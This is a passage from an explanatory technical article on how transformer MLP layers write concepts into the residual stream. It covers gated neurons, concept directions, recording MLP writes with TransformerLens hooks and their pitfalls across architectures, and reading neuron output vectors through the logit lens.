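# Reading the concepts that MLP layers write into a transformer's residual stream

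## What do MLP layers add to the residual stream?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's text-generating AI models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token position, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which two kinds of layer revise step by step. Attention layers bring in information from other positions. MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layers") process each position separately, passing its vector through a wide layer of simple units called neurons.

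Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a transformer represent, and MLP layers have been especially hard to interpret. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mostly studied toy models without MLP layers. They called this a major weakness, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Still, their paper introduced a way of looking at transformers that most later work on MLP layers assumes.

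### One token position through a block

The vector at each position starts out as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model stores for that token. It then goes through a stack of blocks, each with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. Each layer computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the existing one. Elhage and colleagues named this running total the residual stream.

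Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps of a block in this order:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x, \text{earlier positions})$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The MLP layer's input, $x_{\text{mid}}$, is a sum that already includes what attention added in the same block. The MLP layer can therefore respond to information that attention has just brought from earlier in the sentence, even though it has no access to other positions itself. An MLP write is the vector $\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$ for one layer at one token position on one input.

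After the last block, the model normalizes the final vector at each position and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Attention and MLP layers change the stream only by adding to it, so the final vector before normalization is the sum of the embedding, every attention output and every MLP write at that position.

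Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a vector to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers can affect later layers only through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, but the channel is still crowded, because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons upstream as there are dimensions to carry their output. This is a good reason to look at single MLP writes, since each comes from one known layer, while the total mixes the output of every earlier layer.

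### Inside the MLP layer

Let $h$ stand for $x_{\text{mid}}$ after normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size. A plain MLP layer then does two things:

$$a = \phi(W_{\text{in}} h), \qquad \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) = W_{\text{out}}\, a$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. Its dot product with $h$ measures how well the stream matches the pattern stored in that row, and the function $\phi$ turns the result into the neuron's activation, a single number. With ReLU, the simplest choice, $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero. GELU is a smoothed relative of ReLU. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ also belongs to one neuron, and this column is the neuron's output vector, $w_i$. Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so

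$$\text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

An MLP layer's write is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. Some models also add a constant bias vector, though many recent ones don't. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) calls each term of this sum a "sub-update". A model with 10 layers and 3,000 neurons per layer makes 30,000 sub-updates for every token, and only a few of them have high activations.

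Most current models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two vectors on the input side instead of one, a gate vector $g_i$ and an input vector $u_i$. In the variant called SwiGLU the activation is

$$a_i = \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot h) \times (u_i \cdot h)$$

where $\text{Swish}(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, again a smooth curve that resembles ReLU. The second half of the layer stays as it was, so the write is still $\sum_i a_i w_i$. The layer now needs three weight matrices, and Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. In a test on a text-to-text model, log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". By April 2026, when Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture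 Comparison*, last updated a survey of open models, SwiGLU had replaced activation functions like GELU.

Gating matters a lot for interpreting MLP writes because it lets a neuron strongly subtract its output vector as well as add it. ReLU never goes below zero, and GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron without gating either adds its output vector or does almost nothing. In a gated neuron, suppose the gate product is 3, which Swish turns into about 2.86. If the input product is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the layer adds the output vector. If the input product is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the layer subtracts the output vector just as strongly.

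Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give an example of how this could work, using a neuron whose gate vector matches "a verb comes next" and whose input and output vectors both lie along the direction for the token "review". When a verb is due, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing component along that direction, promoting "review" if the component is positive and suppressing it if negative. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $w_i$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. So a gated neuron's output vector alone does not show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a concept.

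### Concepts as directions

A concept direction is a direction in the residual stream whose strength tracks the presence of a concept. The strength is the dot product of the stream with a unit vector $d$ along that direction. Researchers use directions rather than the stream's individual coordinates because the coordinates aren't special. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Because dot products distribute over sums, the strengths of the embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP writes along $d$ add up to the strength of the final stream, so one can measure how much each layer contributed.

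The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts this way. It grew out of work on word embeddings, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) popularized the hypothesis for modern networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums in a spiral. The weak version, that models represent some concepts as directions, has a lot of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a concept that isn't represented as a direction doesn't contradict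 it.

Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one location in it, one concept and one dataset. A model of the board game Othello shows how much the choice of concept can matter. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction in the activations, told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers used probes to tell "my piece" from "your piece" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The activations did contain a direction, but for a slightly different concept from the one people first tried. The linear representation hypothesis also has more than one formal meaning. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) restates it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

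Superposition means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, or, in the residual stream, more concepts than the stream has dimensions. The concepts' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so a strong signal along one shows up faintly along others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this interference. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. The resulting interference did little harm because two rare features are seldom active together. Superposition is also the usual explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things, though researchers disagree about how far single neurons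 are interpretable.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of dimensions needed to store $m$ concepts. They assume that at most $k$ concepts are active at once and that a linear probe has to recover each one to within a fixed error. On the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are then enough, so with $k$ fixed, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, whereas with a nonlinear decoder it would only about double them.

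Their proof relies on the fact that the direction along which a model writes a concept need not be the best direction along which to read it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy". In a version of their example with made-up numbers, the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A happy text with no cat in it gives the vector (1, 1), whose dot product with the "cat" writing direction is 1, a false alarm. The probe vector (1, −1) correctly gives 0 for that text and 1 for a text with a cat. A probe for a concept has to be at right angles to the other concepts' writing directions, so it can differ considerably from the concept's own writing direction.

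### A worked example

In a small example, the stream has three dimensions and the MLP layer has two neurons. Before the MLP layer, the stream is (1, 0.5, 0). The concept direction is (0, 1, 0).

| | Activation | Output vector | Activation × output vector | Along (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.5 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | +3 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | (0, −1, 1) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |
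| MLP write | | | (0, 2.5, 0.5) | +2.5 |

The new state is (1, 0.5, 0) + (0, 2.5, 0.5) = (1, 3, 0.5). The concept now has strength 3, but this layer contributed only 2.5 of it, which can't be determined from the new state alone. Looking only at the layer's total write would also hide the fact that the second neuron partly cancelled the first. If neuron 2 is gated and its activation on another input is −0.5, its term becomes (0, 0.5, −0.5), which raises the concept even though the neuron's output vector is the same.

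### Is the residual stream linear?

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", a phrase that is easy to overinterpret. The computer scientist John Hewitt objects to the phrase in a short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, and asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in.

Hewitt accepts that, on any given run, the stream at a late layer exactly equals the sum of everything that earlier layers added, each with weight one (plus the embedding, which Hewitt's formula leaves out). But changing one term also changes later terms, because each layer computes its own term from the stream it receives. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ at layer 10, the stream at layer 20 does not simply shift by $v$, because layers 11 to 20 all get different inputs and produce different outputs. These outputs change nonlinearly, mainly because of the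 activation functions and the normalization. Attention complicates the effect further by drawing on other positions.

Adding one neuron in a later MLP layer to the two-neuron example shows this. Ignoring normalization, the new neuron's activation is the strength along (0, 1, 0) minus 1, or zero if that is negative, and its output vector is (0, 0, 2). The stream arrives as (1, 3, 0.5), so the activation is 2 and the final state is (1, 3, 4.5). Subtracting the first MLP write from the final state gives (1, 0.5, 4). But without that write, the later neuron would have received a strength of only 0.5 and stayed at zero, so the final state would have been (1, 0.5, 0). The ledger correctly lists what each layer added, but subtracting one write doesn't remove the later writes that depended on it.

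Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the others, so the property cannot be worth much. This seems to undervalue additivity a little, since a sum in which every weight is one lets a researcher split a state into parts by layer, and a sum with only one nonzero weight does not. Hewitt's main point still holds, because additivity only supports claims about what a layer wrote on a given run. Claims about how that write affected later layers or the output need an experiment, and Hewitt wants methods that assume linearity to be justified by their empirical results instead of by the architecture.

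Hewitt also places a normalization after $W_{\text{out}}$, where some models have one. In those models, the sum over neurons equals the vector before normalization. RMSNorm, a common kind, multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and divides the vector by one number that depends on the input. A researcher who records that number can apply the same scaling to each neuron's contribution, so that the contributions sum to the vector the layer adds.

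### Models without a plain running sum

Some of the newest open models have changed the sum itself. DeepSeek's models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keep several parallel streams. With the streams stacked as rows of a matrix $X$, a layer $F$ updates them like this:

$$X_{\text{new}} = B X + C\,F(A X)$$

Here $A$ blends the streams into one input for the layer, $C$ spreads the layer's output back over them, and $B$ mixes the streams with each other. All three depend partly on the input. DeepSeek constrains each row and column of $B$ to sum to one, so the sum of the streams still behaves very nearly like an ordinary residual stream, with each write scaled by the entries of $C$. However, later layers read their own blends of the streams, not this sum. Each MLP layer is a mixture of experts, a large set of small MLPs of which the model runs only a few per token, so the sum over neurons covers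 only the experts that ran.

The Kimi team's July 2026 announcement of its K3 model describes another departure, Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) explains that each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, and that the layer computes the weights by attention over them. An MLP write can still be recorded as a vector, but its weight varies between later layers, from high to almost zero.

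*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. The great majority of published results on what MLP layers write come from models that simply add each layer's output to a single stream.

### Two sources of evidence

In the formula $\sum_i a_i w_i$, the output vectors $w_i$ are stored weights. They stay the same for every input, and anyone with the model file can inspect them without running the model. The activations $a_i$ exist only while the model processes a text, so researchers have to record them with hooks, which are pieces of code attached to points inside the model. In the two-neuron example, a researcher can read from the weights that neuron 1 moves the concept by 2 for each unit of activation and neuron 2 by −1, but has to record the activations to find that they were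 1.5 and 0.5 on this input.

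## How do hooks record what each MLP layer writes?

PyTorch, the software library that runs most open models, builds a network out of nested modules. A transformer block is a module, and so are its attention layer, its MLP layer and each weight matrix inside them. A forward hook is a function that researchers attach to a module. Each time the module finishes computing, PyTorch calls the function with the module's input and output. If the function only stores copies of these, the model's computation doesn't change. If it returns a new array, PyTorch uses that array in place of the module's output, which is how researchers change activations in experiments.

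Researchers could also call the modules by hand, but it's easy to leave out a step. One commenter on the post *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* (2023) tried to reproduce its numbers by passing inputs directly to an attention module, but got wrong results because they had skipped the normalization that comes first. A hook prevents this mistake because the model computes the module's input itself.

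TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, gives each recording point a name. Each hook point is a small module that passes its input through unchanged (TransformerLens, *The Hook System*). Until recently, the library reimplemented every model it supported, and any difference from the original was a potential bug. In April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new design that loads the implementation from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, and wraps hook points around it. The new design covered 48 architectures at release.

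### The recording points in a block

In a standard block, five recording points matter for MLP writes:

| What it holds | Name in TransformerLens 3 | Older name | Numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention | `hook_in` | `hook_resid_pre` | stream width |
| Stream between attention and MLP, $x_{\text{mid}}$ | `ln2.hook_in` | `hook_resid_mid` | stream width |
| Neuron activations, $a_i$ | `mlp.out.hook_in` | `mlp.hook_post` | number of neurons |
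| MLP write | `mlp.hook_out` | `hook_mlp_out` | stream width |
| Stream after the MLP | `hook_out` | `hook_resid_post` | stream width |

The library's documentation is inconsistent about the second row. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the name for both the attention output and the stream after attention, even though the stream also includes what it held before attention. The code takes the stream after attention from `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the normalization before the MLP, as documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*.

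This code records every MLP write for one prompt in GPT-2 and then checks each of them:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu", dtype=torch.float32)
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The capital of Germany is")

writes = []
for i in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    before = cache[f"blocks.{i}.ln2.hook_in"]
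    write = cache[f"blocks.{i}.mlp.hook_out"]
    after = cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_out"]
    gap = (after - before - write).norm() / write.norm()
    print(i, gap.item())
    writes.append(write[0])

writes = torch.stack(writes)   # layers x positions x stream width
```

The MLP layer only adds to the stream, so the state after it minus the state before it should equal the write, up to rounding error. The printed gaps should be well below one part in ten thousand. A large gap usually means that one of the three names refers to something else in this architecture. The check takes three lines and is worth running on every new model.

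A second check tests the neuron activations. Multiplying them by $W_{\text{out}}$ and adding the bias, if there is one, should reproduce the recorded write.

### Accumulated stream, layer write and neuron share

People often say a concept is "in layer 20" without specifying which of three vectors they read. The residual stream at layer 20 contains everything the embedding and all layers so far have added. The MLP write contains only what that layer's MLP added. A neuron's share is one term $a_i w_i$ of that write. In the two-neuron example above, the concept's strength was 3 in the stream, 2.5 in the MLP write and −0.5 in the second neuron's share.

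TransformerLens has a separate function for each reading. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), `accumulated_resid` returns the running totals, `decompose_resid` returns each layer's contribution, and `get_full_resid_decomposition` breaks the stream down to single neurons. These functions depend on the internals of the older model class, according to a comment in the same source file, so with the new class it is safer to take vectors from the cache by name, as the code above does.

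The same file has an example that shows how the readings differ. A tiny model trained on children's stories gets the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", and the code decodes the accumulated stream before each block to see how highly " road" ranks among about 50,000 tokens. It ranks 78th two blocks before the end, 387th before the last block and 6th after it. The last block has an attention layer as well as an MLP layer, and either could have improved the rank by suppressing competing tokens, so the ranks alone can't show that the MLP layer wrote " road". That requires reading the two layers' outputs separately.

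Some tools provide only the accumulated stream. According to *Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM, a program for running models quickly, can save the stream at chosen layers. Subtracting one layer's saved state from the next gives the combined output of attention and MLP, and the two can't be separated afterwards. *NNsight Utils* lists separate functions in the nnterp library for the output of a block, its attention layer and its MLP layer. nnterp builds on nnsight, which lets researchers use ordinary Python to work with a model's internal values without registering hooks themselves. nnsight can also run the same code remotely on models too large for a researcher's own machine.

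The distinction also matters for tools trained on recorded activations. The repository *gemma scope 2 4b it* offers sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features, for one of Google's Gemma 3 models. It has separate sets for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. An autoencoder trained on the stream may give meaningless features for an MLP write, because the vectors it was trained on differ from MLP writes in typical size and contents.

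### Architectures where the standard names mislead

In GPT-J, Pythia, Phi and several other model families, attention and the MLP run in parallel. Both read the stream as it was at the start of the block, and the model then adds both outputs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{MLP}(x)$$

In parallel blocks, attention and the MLP each normalize their input first. These blocks have no residual stream state between attention and the MLP, so TransformerLens leaves out the corresponding hook. The subtraction check then becomes whether the residual stream after the block minus the stream before it equals the attention output plus the MLP write. The interpretation changes as well, because what attention adds in one block can't affect an MLP layer until the next block.

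Other models normalize a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo 2 normalizes after attention and after the MLP instead of before them, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*. Google's Gemma 2 normalizes both before and after them, as its implementation in MaxText shows. In these models, a hook on the MLP module records the vector before the final normalization, but the layer writes the normalized vector. The two vectors can differ greatly in length, and also in direction, because the normalization has a learned weight for each coordinate.

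The code above would have a second problem with OLMo 2. In this model, the library uses the name `ln2` for the normalization after the MLP, so `ln2.hook_in` holds the raw MLP output instead of the middle state. The correct place to read the middle state is the MLP's input. In *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*, RecreationalMath proposed an automatic test to check that the library's `hook_resid_mid` name still points there.

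BLOOM, an older multilingual model, adds the residual stream to its modules' outputs inside the modules. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.bloom_mlp module* shows that the MLP module takes the current stream as an extra input. A plain PyTorch hook on the module's output therefore records the updated stream, which a researcher could easily mistake for the write. The stream vector is usually much longer than any one write, so an unusually long "write" suggests this mistake.

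When a model keeps several residual streams, recovering a layer's write by subtraction requires the model's own update rule. In the DeepSeek-V4 models, for example, the change from one state to the next includes the mixing of the streams as well as the write. AltUp models also carry a stack of streams, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block module* provides the whole stack under one name and the currently active stream under another.

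Mixture-of-experts layers make neuron activations harder to interpret. The MLP module still outputs one vector, but a small network called a router chooses which experts produce it for each token. Neuron 500 of one expert is unrelated to neuron 500 of another, so recorded activations can't be interpreted without a record of which experts ran. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can also change which one the router chooses, and therefore which neurons write to the stream. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* tested the Mixtral model in half precision and found that the logits' absolute error, compared with the default model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using a more precise number format.

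### Folded and centered weights

Processing the weights means rewriting them to make the model easier to analyse without changing its predictions. Two kinds of processing matter here.

The first is folding. After normalization rescales the stream, it multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight $\gamma$, and then the MLP multiplies the result by $W_{\text{in}}$. One can merge the two multiplications into a single matrix:

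$$W_{\text{in}}(\gamma \odot \hat{h}) = (W_{\text{in}}\,\text{diag}(\gamma))\,\hat{h}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rescaled stream and $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Folding changes the neurons' input weights but not their activations or the MLP write. It only works if the normalization comes before the matrix. In OLMo 2 the normalization comes after, and RecreationalMath notes that folding there would corrupt the weights.

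The second kind, centering, does change the recorded write. It subtracts the average of each output vector's coordinates from every coordinate, so each write sums to zero. This doesn't affect what later layers compute, because LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, subtracts the average from the stream anyway. But it can change the dot products a researcher calculates. The MLP write in the two-neuron example was (0, 2.5, 0.5), with an average of 1. Centering turns it into (−1, 1.5, −0.5), and its strength along the concept direction (0, 1, 0) falls from 2.5 to 1.5. If the concept direction is centered as well, both versions of the write give the same dot product. RMSNorm does not subtract the average, so centering would change what a model that uses it computes.

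The subtraction check can't detect any of this, since centering affects both the stream and the writes. TransformerLens used to fold and center weights by default when loading a model, but the version 3 loader leaves them unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Someone who moves an old script to the new loader can therefore get different vectors from the same model and prompt without any error message. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processed weights for decoding vectors into words and for studying the stream's length, and the raw weights for matching the original model's logits. A concept direction and the writes it is compared with should come from the same version of the weights.

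### Long vectors and extreme coordinates

The residual stream tends to get longer with depth. If a model adds $n$ vectors of length $r$ that are all at right angles to each other, the total has length $r\sqrt{n}$, so after 64 additions the stream is eight times as long as a single write. In real models, later layers often write longer vectors, so the stream can grow faster than this.

Because each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, a write's effect on the next layer depends roughly on its size relative to the stream. A write of length $r$ is half the length of a stream of length $2r$, but only an eighth the length of a stream of length $8r$. Comparing raw strengths across layers therefore makes late layers look more important than they are. Dividing each strength by the stream's length at that point corrects for this, and it's sensible to report both the raw and relative strengths.

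A few coordinates can also be far larger than the rest, often at the first token. This distorts cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way. For example, if two vectors of 4,096 coordinates both have a value of 1,000 in the same coordinate and random values of +1 or −1 everywhere else, their cosine similarity is about 0.996, even though their other coordinates are unrelated. Researchers can subtract the average vector over many texts, or repeat the comparison without the largest coordinates to see whether the result changes.

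Some projects leave out tokens with extreme vectors. *Steering Denoiser*, a small project on Gemma 2, excluded the 5% of tokens with the longest vectors from its training data. That is reasonable if those vectors are noise, but when an MLP layer writes a huge vector at the first token, that vector isn't noise, and the model may depend on it.

### Rounding

Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only about two to three significant digits. Between 256 and 512, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart. If a coordinate of the stream is 300 and the MLP adds 0.9, the result rounds back to 300. The hook on the MLP records 0.9, while subtracting the stream's state before the addition from its state after gives 0. Both values are correct, because the layer produced 0.9 and the stream did not change. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, the spacing at that size is about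 0.00003, so the two readings agree.

Rounding also makes it easy to dismiss real mistakes. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* warns that small bugs and accumulated rounding errors look the same until someone measures them, and suggests rerunning the model in 64-bit precision as an easy way to tell them apart. A discrepancy due to rounding should shrink dramatically, while a wrong hook will leave the gap unchanged. Even a model loaded in float32 may not run at full precision, because PyTorch has a setting that lets some graphics cards multiply float32 matrices in a shorter format called TF32. The subtraction check won't reveal this, because it only tests an addition, but the check that rebuilds a write from its neurons can.

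### Which token, and whether to average

A 10-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 320 MLP writes, one for each layer and position. Researchers often look at the last position, where the model predicts the next token. But a concept may be strongest at the earlier position where the text mentions it, and a name split into several tokens may only become recognizable at its last token.

Averaging over positions avoids having to choose one, but it can hide what the layer wrote. Suppose a layer writes a concept with strength 2 at one of ten positions and 0 at the others. The average is 0.2. If an extreme vector at the first token has strength −20 along the same direction, the average becomes −1.8, and the layer appears to suppress a concept that it wrote. Many libraries add a special start token to each prompt, so the first position may not be part of the text. It's better to look at the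 individual positions before averaging, and to leave out padding tokens, which only make prompts the same length.

It is easy to mix up positions and layers, and the TransformerLens source file that traces "road" appears to do so in another example. That example looks for the component that contributes most to " road", using an array of 10 components by 1 prompt by 7 positions. The code finds the largest entry in the whole array, but then uses its index as a component number. Index 5 therefore gives the label for the attention layer of block 3, but in the flattened array it is the first component, the token embedding, at the sixth position, " cross". According to the same file, keeping track of indexes and dimensions is the biggest source of bugs in the code.

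### How much memory does a recording need?

Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 dimensions. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens in a 16-bit format, which takes 2 bytes per number, all the MLP writes together need

$$32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.54 \text{ GB}$$

Using float32 doubles this figure. Also recording the stream before and after each MLP, for the subtraction check, triples it. The model has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, and their activations take about 1.4 GB in 16-bit numbers. Storing each neuron's contribution as a full vector would take 5.9 terabytes, but this is unnecessary because multiplying the activations by the output vectors in the model file gives the same result.

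By default, `run_with_cache` stores the activations at every hook point, including the attention patterns, which grow with the square of the prompt length. For this prompt, the patterns would take 8.6 GB. A `names_filter` limits the cache to chosen hook points. Even with this filter, the MLP writes for a million tokens of text would take about 262 GB, so researchers running large studies usually record only a few layers or process the vectors as they are produced.

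Speed can also decide which tool is practical. *vLLM-Lens* (2026), the announcement of a recording tool built on vLLM, compared several libraries on 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-parameter model, recording one layer's residual stream at every token. The tool was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's own library, 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. The tool's developers ran the test, mostly with default settings. They did not record MLP writes, but the differences in speed are large enough to matter for a recording job of this size.

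### A study that recorded all three states

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, used recordings before attention, after attention and after the MLP to ask how each layer changes the relations between tokens. The method takes all the stream vectors for a prompt at one layer and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $H$, with one row for each of the $T$ tokens and one column for each of the $D$ dimensions. It subtracts the average row to get $\tilde{H}$ and computes the token covariance map:

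$$C = \frac{1}{D}\tilde{H}\tilde{H}^{\top}$$

Each entry of $C$ measures how similarly two tokens' vectors deviate from the average. To summarize the map in one number, Eliasof takes its eigenvalues, which measure how much variation lies along each independent pattern across tokens, and divides them by their sum to get shares $p_i$. The effective rank is then

$$\text{erank}(C) = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

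Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. A low effective rank means a few patterns account for most of the differences between tokens.

Across 14 models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum, which Eliasof calls the bottleneck, partway through the network and then rose again. To see which layers were responsible, Eliasof recorded the three states in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three of the benchmarks, for a total of 480 model–example pairs. At the bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by an average of 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Both changes had the same sign in all six combinations of model and benchmark.

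The consistency is encouraging, but Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel. Its state "after attention" has to be constructed by adding the attention output to the incoming stream, and no layer receives it as input. Adding the MLP write first would be equally valid and could give different numbers, because effective rank is not additive. In Qwen, the MLP does receive the state after attention, so the split between the two layers is easier to interpret.

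Extreme vectors might also explain part of the result. With ten tokens and nine equal eigenvalues, the effective rank is 9. If one eigenvalue becomes 1,000 times larger, the effective rank drops to about 1.06. An MLP layer that writes one enormous vector at the first token would therefore appear to compress the whole prompt. Eliasof tested other ways of scaling the vectors, and the minimum inside the network appeared in 99.97% of observations with the covariance map and in 91% when every centered vector had the same length. Vector length is therefore unlikely to explain the entire pattern, but these tests don't rule out extreme tokens, because a single huge vector also shifts the average that the method subtracts from all the others. Repeating the measurement without the first token would be a more direct test.

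## How can an MLP write be turned into words?

A recorded MLP write is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A transformer already turns such a list into words when it applies its unembedding matrix to the final residual stream. Most methods for reading MLP writes apply the same matrix earlier in the network, some after a correction.

### From the logit lens to single neurons

The blogger nostalgebraist described the simplest version, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the residual stream partway through a model and applies the final normalization and the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. This gives every token a score, so a researcher can see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. The original post used GPT-2, and nostalgebraist later tried the lens on other models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

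Used this way, the lens reads the accumulated stream. In 2022, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues turned it on the MLP layers themselves, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Let $u_k$ be the row of the unembedding that belongs to token $k$. If an MLP layer adds a write $m$ to the stream $x$, then, leaving out normalization,

$$u_k \cdot (x + m) = u_k \cdot x + u_k \cdot m$$

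The write therefore has its own score for every token, $u_k \cdot m$. Since the write is a sum over neurons, its score splits further:

$$u_k \cdot m = \sum_i a_i\,(u_k \cdot w_i)$$

The product $u_k \cdot w_i$ depends only on the weights and gives each neuron a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The activation $a_i$ determines how strongly the neuron applies that ranking on a particular input.

To find out whether these rankings mean anything, the researchers sampled 10 neurons per layer from two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, which they call WikiLM. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each neuron and noted any pattern that at least four of them shared. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom". The students did the same for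 random vectors and for complete MLP writes. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern:

| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons' output vectors | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole MLP writes | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Whole MLP writes, counting function words and punctuation as patterns | 39.4% | 46% |

Single neurons did much better than random vectors, but the ratings are rough. The students took 8.5 minutes per vector and found the task hard, so they probably missed some patterns. They could also be generous. In the paper's sample annotation, 24 of the 30 tokens count as "positions/directions", including "lead" and "Then" as well as "front" and "rear". Even for random vectors, people found patterns in about a fifth of the top tokens. Every vector has a list of top tokens, so a plausible list is only weak evidence unless it beats this baseline.

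The third row shows that, without function words, complete MLP writes were about as unreadable as random vectors. One reason is that so many neurons contribute. Geva and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution as the size of its activation times the length of its output vector. In layers with 4,096 neurons, the ten strongest typically made up only about 5% of the total. The top tokens of the sum can then be words that many neurons promote slightly and no neuron promotes much. The researchers also found a small group of neurons, under 2% of each model's total, that sometimes dominate a write and promote either very common or very rare tokens.

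Two further experiments suggest that the single-neuron readings are related to how the model behaves. The first examined 1,579 cases in a larger GPT-2 where an MLP layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place. The ten strongest neurons gave that token a mean score of 1.3. When a layer moved a token out of first place, that token's mean score was only 0.1, so tokens mostly seem to lose their lead because the layer promotes others. In the second, researchers spent less than five minutes picking ten neurons with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting text.

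### Scoring one write

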